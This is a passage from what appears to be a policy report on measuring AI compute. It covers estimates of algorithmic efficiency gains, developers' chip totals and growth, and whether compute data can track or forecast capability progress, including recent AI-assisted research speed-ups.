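|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² |

If the requirement falls sixfold a year, it reaches about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. After three years, the requirement would be eight times higher at the threefold rate than at the sixfold rate. A company with 1,000 H100s, running at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, would then need about three and a half months to train the model at the threefold rate, or two weeks at the sixfold rate.

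### How researchers estimate the rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Researchers had tested all of them on how well they predicted standard collections of text. The analysis started from a scaling law that relates loss to a model's parameters and training tokens, and assumed that better methods make each parameter and token count for more every year:

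**loss = floor + A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β**

A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Effective parameters are the actual number of parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date, and effective tokens are defined the same way. Since training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, effective compute grows by the product of the two factors. If a year's improvements multiplied effective parameters by 1.5 and effective tokens by 1.9, effective compute would grow about 2.9-fold with no extra chips.

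The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time ran from about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to yearly reductions of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. Extrapolating the central rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold reduction, but the data contain no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold reduction. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because it ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training.

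In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used capability scores instead of loss. In their formula, capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*, better methods raise *b*. Among frontier models, leaving out distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With the average *k* of 0.168, the yearly fall in the compute needed was:

**e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6-fold**

Because *k* is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a great deal. The estimated fall is fourfold with the value from the LLaMA 2 family and twentyfold with the value from LLaMA 3.1. The full range was about 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. When the researchers followed the models with the highest *b* instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

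A December 2025 analysis used a simpler method on models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it found the least training compute any model had needed to reach that level, then measured how fast this minimum fell. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold. One level implied a fall of 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of such estimates, warns that the trend line for each level depends on only a handful of models.

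A critic objected that a few inefficient models drove the result. Many researchers thought that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had reached their scores by using a lot of compute with mediocre methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a level, the compute needed for that level appears to fall sharply when an efficient model matches it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with far less estimated compute, but the field's methods had not changed substantially in that week.

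But removing both models lowered the weighted average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. A more lasting objection is that the rates differed enormously between levels. The analysis's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

| Estimate | Models | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---:|
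| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models, without distilled ones | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | About 6-fold |
| December 2025 analysis | 2023–2025, including distilled ones | Average of ten benchmarks | 16- to 60-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small models built with 2019–2025 methods | Ten fairly easy benchmarks | 1.57-fold |

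Epoch AI's survey gives a best guess of tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of these estimates measure different things. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much more capability the leading developers could get each year from the same compute.

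Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress, partly because followers can learn from the leader's model. Suppose one company trains a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a rival distils it into an equally capable one with 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a 100-fold catch-up gain, but the rival needed the first company's model to achieve it. The 16- to 60-fold estimate measures catch-up. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which brings their sixfold estimate closer to frontier progress. Catch-up matters more to a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to smaller developers, while frontier progress matters more to someone following the best models.

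The estimates also cover different stages of training. The threefold figure leaves out reasoning training, which improved efficiency roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, according to Epoch AI's survey. Newer scores include that gain, but the compute figures matched to them often cover only pre-training. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is used at inference instead.

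The estimate also depends on the benchmark. Developers may tune newer models to tests that didn't exist when older models came out, which makes progress look faster than it was. Patel and Han's easy questions could make progress look slower, since they may not measure improvements in programming or hard mathematics. Their small training runs also may not have shown gains that appear only at larger scale.

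Most of these studies also have to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets, although methods improved while budgets grew. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

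### Better data and larger scale

OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released V3. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Epoch AI thinks better data and the growing scale of training each explain part of this discrepancy.

A sceptical essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), illustrates the role of data with nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. The essay suggests this plausible split:

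| Source of saving | Factor |
|---|---:|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better suited to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| **Product** | **600** |

Cheaper hardware doesn't reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, and better-suited software mostly helps chips do them faster. Learning algorithms and data together account for a factor of 40, or about 1.7-fold a year. Correcting a FLOP count by the whole fall in cost would therefore overstate algorithmic progress.

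Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the larger historical gains came from. They took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains over an LSTM, the main type of language model before transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold.

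Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested, the total came to less than 100-fold at small scale, far below the historical estimate of 22,000-fold. The researchers therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. At a fairly high loss, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating to a typical large training run in 2023, they estimated a gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, from three sources:

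- The change from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between parameters and training tokens contributed 3.7. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used.
- All the other improvements contributed about 2.6.

The first two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both yield larger gains as models grow. Developers with large budgets have therefore gained more from algorithmic progress than universities or small companies. Applying one correction to every row of a compute report would be wrong, because a factor that suits a frontier developer could greatly exaggerate the gain for a user training small models.

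Estimates also depend on which older model researchers use for comparison. Suppose a developer builds larger mixture-of-experts transformers every year without changing the method. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, because the gap widens with scale, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of two, which amounts to no progress. Both calculations are correct, so an estimate of algorithmic progress means little unless researchers state which older model they used.

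These conclusions depend on a bold extrapolation from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to a 2023 estimate for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is probably easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### Why the price of AI is falling even faster

The price of AI has fallen quickly too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

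The price of each level of performance fell more slowly as that level became more common, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

Customers pay for inference, so cheaper chips, more competition or a decision to sell at a loss could lower the price without any change in training compute. Training compute can also rise while the price falls. Suppose a developer replaces a model of 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, with one of 20 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The new model takes twice as much compute to train but only a fifth as much to process each token. If it is about as capable, the developer can charge much less for it.

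*The Price of Progress* (2025), another study by Gundlach and colleagues, tried to isolate the contribution of better algorithms. The price of a given score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. The researchers looked only at openly downloadable models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. That left an improvement of about threefold a year. This figure measures how efficiently models run, so its match with the threefold estimate for training is largely a coincidence. Developers can make running models more efficient by distilling large models into small ones.

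Estimates of how fast prices fall also vary widely by method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared three ways of measuring price changes over 2025 and 2026, using posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same model fell by only about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, Zhu found a fall of about 52%, or roughly twofold. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Roodman and Bye's rate is much faster, probably because they focus on the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which few customers may be using.

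### What this means for a compute report

A flat compute total can hide rapid progress. Suppose AI developers use 1 billion chip-hours for training in one quarter and the same amount in a quarter two years later. If their methods become three times as efficient each year, the later chip-hours are equivalent to 9 billion of the earlier ones. If their methods become six times as efficient each year, the equivalent is 36 billion. Even if developers halved their compute over one year, a sixfold gain in efficiency would triple their effective compute.

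The uncertainty grows with time. With Epoch AI's interval of 2- to 50-fold a year, the later quarter would be worth between 4 billion and 2.5 trillion of the earlier chip-hours. If an office published a single figure for effective compute, that figure would mostly reflect its assumption about algorithmic progress. It would do better to report the physical total and show the trend under a few different assumptions.

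The correction should also apply only to training. If an office multiplied a total that includes customer use by an estimate of training efficiency, it would treat the compute used to write a doctor's note as training compute. Including research compute causes another problem, because experiments help produce the better methods. If the office multiplied both research and training compute by the efficiency gain, it would count the benefit of successful experiments partly as algorithmic progress and partly as extra compute.

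The same uncertainty affects legal thresholds. A regulator that wanted to keep covering models with the capability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP would, after two years, have to lower its threshold to about 10²⁵ FLOP if the compute needed fell threefold a year, or to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it fell sixfold. If the regulator underestimated the rate, it would miss capable models, and if it overestimated the rate, it would have to review many weaker ones.

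### Could an office keep the correction up to date?

An office could re-estimate algorithmic progress every year from new benchmark scores. It would need each model's release date, capability and training compute. Release dates are public, and Epoch AI already updates its Capabilities Index regularly. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a statistical method that gives better-justified uncertainty ranges.

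The main missing data is training compute, which leading developers often keep secret. An office that collected these figures in confidence could make better estimates than outside researchers, especially if developers also reported groups of models trained with the same method at different scales. Ho and colleagues had only three such groups. With ten groups from several companies, the office could estimate *k* much more reliably and test whether it changes with scale.

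An office using these benchmarks should save every version of its data and recalculate earlier years when the method changes. Epoch AI recalculates its whole index when it adds models and tests, so old scores can shift by a few points. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI capability, stopped using the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 because the index's new version had rescored only the latest models, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023.

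Zhu found that removing benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but moved the estimated yearly price change by 0.49 log points, compared with a headline fall of 0.73. A rate of progress depends on the distances between models as well as their order, so an office could have a convincing ranking and still get the correction badly wrong.

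Controlled experiments would avoid some of these problems. An office could train small models with old and new methods each year, as Patel and Han did, and compare the compute each needed. A run of 10²² FLOP would take about 7,000 H100-hours, or $35,000 at $5 an hour, so a dozen runs would be affordable. But the results would cover only public methods, and frontier developers keep many of their best methods secret. The office could use the experiments to check its benchmark estimate.

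### Does algorithmic progress itself need compute?

If researchers needed a lot of compute to find better methods, a report on research compute could give some warning of future efficiency gains. Barnett (2025) examined how much they need in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listing 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating the compute used for the original papers.

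Many algorithmic improvements took surprisingly little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could now perform in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 improvements needed hardly any operations because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics, though some still needed many chips for testing. Researchers could have developed about half of the improvements with only eight H100s, or with only as many operations as OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

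However, among improvements that used a significant number of operations, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical improvement in this group would take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. The estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, argue that limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress substantially if the most valuable improvements help mainly large models. Researchers would then need a great deal of compute both to recognise those improvements and to benefit from them. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Barnett measured the compute used in the first experiments, and a small experiment can produce an idea whose full value appears only in a much larger training run. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train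 GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

The disagreement matters for the possibility of an intelligence explosion. If AI systems could find much better methods without more chips, AI progress could accelerate sharply while total compute barely changed. Existing models of such an explosion may overstate this risk, because they count gains that came partly from larger training runs as the result of research effort. But many of them use an estimate of only threefold algorithmic progress a year, which may be too low. Epoch AI's survey favours the view that compute is a strong constraint but doesn't rule out an explosion.

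If an aggregated report showed rapid growth in large developers' research compute, that would be a reasonable sign that more efficiency gains were coming, since those developers can test ideas at the scale where they matter. Flat research compute would be much weaker evidence that gains were slowing, because a small team could still discover something as important as the transformer with too few chip-hours to affect the total.

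## What do existing estimates of total compute show about AI progress?

Outsiders have already made rough estimates of the totals that an aggregated report would contain, and Epoch AI's are the most detailed. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes growth in research and training compute as "a crucial ingredient in the improvement of AI capabilities". Comparing these estimates with how AI has progressed is a useful test of using aggregated compute to monitor that progress.

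### From gigawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute by starting from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. For each uncertain quantity, it drew many values from a plausible range and looked at the spread of the resulting estimates.

| Step | Central value | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disclosed capacity | 1,900 MW | Fixed |
| Rounding error | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
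| Correction if the figure includes cooling | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Other error in the figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Power for computing equipment | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Equipment power per watt of server power | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| Delay between a chip's sale and its use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| **H100 equivalents** | **1.74 million** | **1.25 to 2.19 million** |

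The cooling correction has a lopsided range because Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figure most likely covers only computing equipment, but gives a 10% chance that it covers whole buildings. In that case, OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100 equivalents.

The type of chip matters just as much. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts could therefore power about 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 2.4 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling, after allowing for the delay.

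Epoch AI also made a separate estimate from press reports that put OpenAI's cloud spending at $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025. This method divides a company's estimated spending rate at the end of the year by the price of a chip-hour. For example, a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 an hour give about 209,000 H100 equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2024. If the price was actually $1.50, the estimate would be about 272,000.

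| OpenAI's compute (H100 equivalents) | From power | From spending |
|---|---:|---:|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 | 506,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,740,000 | 1,640,000 |
| Growth in 2025 | 4.5-fold | 3.2-fold |

The two methods' estimates for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%, even though both were made without access to OpenAI's records. Their growth estimates differ much more. World capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's capacity grew much faster than that according to the power method but only slightly faster according to the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions.

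Anthropic's growth is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's estimates rise 5.7-fold during 2025, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100 equivalents, but the first is based on spending and the second mainly on a rival's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much on compute as OpenAI in 2025. At OpenAI's prices, that would suggest roughly 690,000 H100 equivalents at the end of the year, or 3.3-fold growth. Anthropic may have had more than this because it paid less per chip-hour, since it relies heavily on cheaper Amazon and Google chips, or because it added most of its capacity late in the year.

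### Most compute is outside the leading developers

If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about 11% of them. If installation takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had 15%. Both shares are consistent with the 10% to 15% that Epoch AI reports.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute. Google and Meta owned about a third, but they used much of it for cloud customers or for selecting advertisements and posts. Epoch AI guesses that their frontier AI divisions used about half of what each company owned, or roughly 15% of the world total. Together, the five developers would then account for 35% to 45% of the world total. Including the compute that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could raise that to nearly half.

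The world's total compute is a poor way to track the best models. Suppose leading developers use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it in a year, while everyone else's grows 2.75-fold. The total triples. If the leading developers had added no compute, the total would still have grown 2.4-fold, and readers might have attributed the slower growth to weak chip production. An official report would show such a halt only if it listed large developers' compute separately.

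Existing official statistics are a poor measure of total compute. The OECD's count of cloud regions treats a location with 200 H100s the same as one with 50,000. It helps show whether researchers in a country can rent a chip nearby, but not how much computing they do. Other estimates use chip deliveries to measure how much compute each country has received. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

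### How fast is compute growing?

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the new chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. Both can be true because sales surged in 2023, when the installed total was still small. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow towards the same rate.

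Leading developers' compute has been growing faster. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

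Spending is an unreliable measure of compute over short periods. AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so a constant budget would normally buy more compute each year. But the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so part of that year's increase in spending only covered higher prices.

Even an accurate count of rated compute can miss a large change in what the chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as editing software, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. The rated 8-bit speed of the same chips had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of rated compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Faster memory, which H100 equivalents don't count, probably explains part of the difference.

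A quarterly report in H100-equivalent hours would have missed this gain. Agents could have handled far more requests without any improvement in the models. The report would also have missed unmet demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When every chip is busy, growth in usage mostly reflects how quickly companies can install more.

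### Do the developers and countries with most compute have the best models?

Comparisons between developers give little support to ranking them by total compute. At the end of 2025, xAI had less than half as much compute as OpenAI, yet it had carried out the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. But that run didn't produce the best model. Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later and trained with roughly an eighth as much compute, scored 150.

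The gap in AI capability between two countries can be smaller than the gap in their chips suggests. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, which is equivalent to about 20 months of growth if capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best openly downloadable model for cybersecurity work, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in October 2026. The comparison is rough, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and can learn from American models, and American developers keep some of their strongest models private. Still, an estimate of the capability gap based on chips alone would probably have been too large.

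### Forecasting capability from compute growth

Compute might still predict the pace of progress even if it can't rank developers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, uses compute to forecast METR's measure of capability, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability succeeds on about half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour.

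The model starts from the idea that a longer time horizon requires more training compute or better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only input that limits how many useful experiments they can run. From 2019 to 2025, compute grew at a steady exponential rate and so did time horizons. If algorithms had not become harder to improve, the extra experiments would have made progress accelerate. The model therefore implies that each improvement takes more compute than the last, and that:

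**doublings of the time horizon per year = constant × doublings of compute per year**

The constant is close to one because the two trends had nearly the same slope. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. Their time horizon at 50% reliability rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. It grew about 3.9-fold a year, very close to the fourfold growth in OpenAI's computing power.

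Under this model, slower compute growth delays progress substantially. If compute quadruples every year, the time horizon doubles every six months, and it takes two and a half years to get from five-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, which are about a month's work. If compute only doubles every year, it takes five years. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than extrapolating the past trend suggests.

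The evidence for the model is weaker than the close match between the two trends suggests. Spending on researchers, the amount of training data and the number of AI companies also grew quickly during those years, and any of them might match the time horizon trend about as well as compute does. To tell which one mattered, we would need a period in which compute growth changed sharply and growth in the others did not.

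The assumption that only compute limits research is also open to doubt. It implies that AI systems can't cause an intelligence explosion by doing researchers' work, because extra labour would have no effect. Whitfill and colleagues say that they chose it partly for simplicity, and they consider a version with human labour in an appendix. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace research compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The data from these four companies didn't settle the question, since one version of the analysis suggested that labour could replace compute quite easily, while another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that researchers needed both.

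### The speed-up of 2024

A change in the pace of progress is a harder test for compute data than a steady trend. Epoch AI dated the 2024 speed-up in its Capabilities Index by fitting the best scores between December 2021 and December 2025 first with a single straight line, then with two lines that met at a bend. Two lines fitted better, with the bend on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards.

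The size and date of the change are uncertain, because only 17 models had set a new record. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the 

speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and its date from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also didn't test whether a smooth curve fit the data better than the two lines, which would suggest that progress had been accelerating gradually all along. But METR's time horizon showed a similar change, a 40% acceleration around October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models.

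Compute data from the time show no matching jump. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Growth in sales of new chips had slowed since 2023, when Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled.

The simpler explanation for the faster progress in 2024 is that a new training method made each chip more useful. The 2023 surge in chip sales could also have contributed, since companies need time to install chips and learn how to use them, and researchers with more chips could have run more of the experiments that led to reasoning models. But growth in chip sales slowed in 2024, and progress did not slow in 2025, as it should have if sales growth drove the pace of progress with a one-year delay.

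### Faster research at Anthropic

The next possible speed-up was at Anthropic, which METR's November 2026 assessment found had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the models may have improved less at messier work.

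Including unreleased models made the acceleration in AI progress clearer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump, at the release of Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold and made a single jump look less likely. An official report that compared compute only with public models would therefore record capability gains late.

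METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI helping with research, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

If that is right, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress, and training compute still grows at the old rate. Methods then have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods used to provide two-thirds of the progress, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

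Better methods require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold improvement from labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra also expects researchers to find the easiest improvements first, and concludes that Anthropic's staff may now be working about ten times as fast. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff reported informally, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

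In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt describes a fourfold speed-up as AI help that is as valuable to the company as having all its technical staff do everything, including coding and meetings, four times as fast without AI. He thought Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached this level.

### Could research compute explain it?

Tadepalli pointed out that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute. If AI lets researchers devise and code many more experiments, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips for running those experiments. Tadepalli based this reply on Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

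The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. The table shows other ways to double progress. "Extra" means relative to what the company would have had if earlier trends had continued.

| Extra research compute | Extra labour needed | Share of the speed-up due to compute |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.5-fold | 0% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 26% |
| 2-fold | 2-fold | 45% |
| 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 71% |

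METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have increased research compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI. Labour would then account for only 55% of that 80%, so the share directly due to AI would fall to about 44%.

Taken literally, the formula implies that if a company's research compute quadruples every year, its progress will speed up by 87% a year with no extra labour, because 4^0.45 is about 1.87. Progress was much steadier than that for years, presumably because improvements became harder to find. The formula is therefore only suitable for estimating the effect of departures from a trend, and analysts have to decide what the trend was.

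It also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If researchers need both, as one version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis suggests, a tenfold increase in labour without more chips might achieve very little. The exponents are uncertain too. A company that spends efficiently should divide its research budget between labour and compute roughly in proportion to their exponents, so its accounts could help check those values. But when Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

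A good reason to increase research compute doesn't prove that Anthropic increased it by the right amount. Chips were scarce in 2026, and customers wanted more of them. Anthropic has published how it divided its research compute in one week in July, but data from a single week can't show whether that compute grew.

Anthropic's spending offers a rough test of Tadepalli's argument. The company's compute bill rose about 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. By the third quarter of 2026 it was running at close to $40 billion a year, having grown nearly fivefold a year since 2025. If the share of compute used for research and the price of compute stayed the same, Anthropic had about 1.8 times as much research compute as it would have had at the earlier growth rate. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make progress about 30% faster and explain almost two-fifths of a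 doubling in the pace of progress, which is roughly enough for Tadepalli's argument to hold.

The result depends heavily on which past trend is used as the baseline. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year on average since 2023. Against that baseline, the company had only 1.2 times as much research compute as expected, enough to make progress about 9% faster. Higher chip prices would reduce both figures.

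The timing doesn't fit perfectly either. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. METR dates the start of the acceleration to October 2025, so most of this surge came too late to have started it. Research compute could still have kept the acceleration going, or Anthropic could have moved chips from other uses to research in late 2025 without raising its total spending.

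Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If AI help made the extra experiments worth running, their results could reasonably count as a benefit of AI. But for a regulator considering a limit on research compute, it matters more whether the acceleration would have continued without the extra chips. Tadepalli thinks the answer strengthens the case for such limits.

### When compute leads and when it follows

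A rise in compute can come before a rise in capability because developers need time to put chips to use and train models on them. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between a chip's sale and its use. A developer may then spend months on experiments, training and testing before releasing a model. Chip orders could therefore indicate a larger model more than half a year before its release. They can also indicate a coming slowdown, since a developer that can't get more chips will eventually have to stop increasing the size of its training runs.

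When a new method works well, growth in compute often follows the progress. The company uses the method to improve a model on chips it already has, customers pay for the better model, and the company uses the money to rent more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending doubled in the next quarter, so someone tracking only the spending would have learned of the company's success later than its customers did.

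The same chips can also be used both to serve existing demand and to support research into later models, and Anthropic's new capacity in 2026 was used partly for each. A total that combined the two uses would not clearly lead or follow gains in capability.

### What official usage data would add

Official data could improve on these estimates most by measuring research chip-hours the same way every quarter. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold or 4.5-fold in 2025, even though OpenAI disclosed its power capacity. Providers could work that out almost immediately from their billing logs. If developers also divided the hours by purpose, analysts could check whether Anthropic's research compute had risen above its earlier trend, and when.

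Some details of usage might give earlier warning than the total. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Such use could grow many times over before it noticeably changed a company's total compute, yet it might reveal a change in how research is done. An office could ask developers for a separate figure for the compute their own research agents use.

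Even good data would take years to show how well compute predicts capability. Since 2022 there have been only two likely changes of pace, in 2024 and at Anthropic from late 2025, and three years of quarterly reports would add just twelve observations of the industry total. An office could learn faster by comparing developers confidentially, since their compute grows at different rates. It could also publish a forecast of capability scores each quarter using compute data, alongside one that continued the past trend. If the compute data didn't make the forecasts more accurate after several years, readers would know to give that data less weight.
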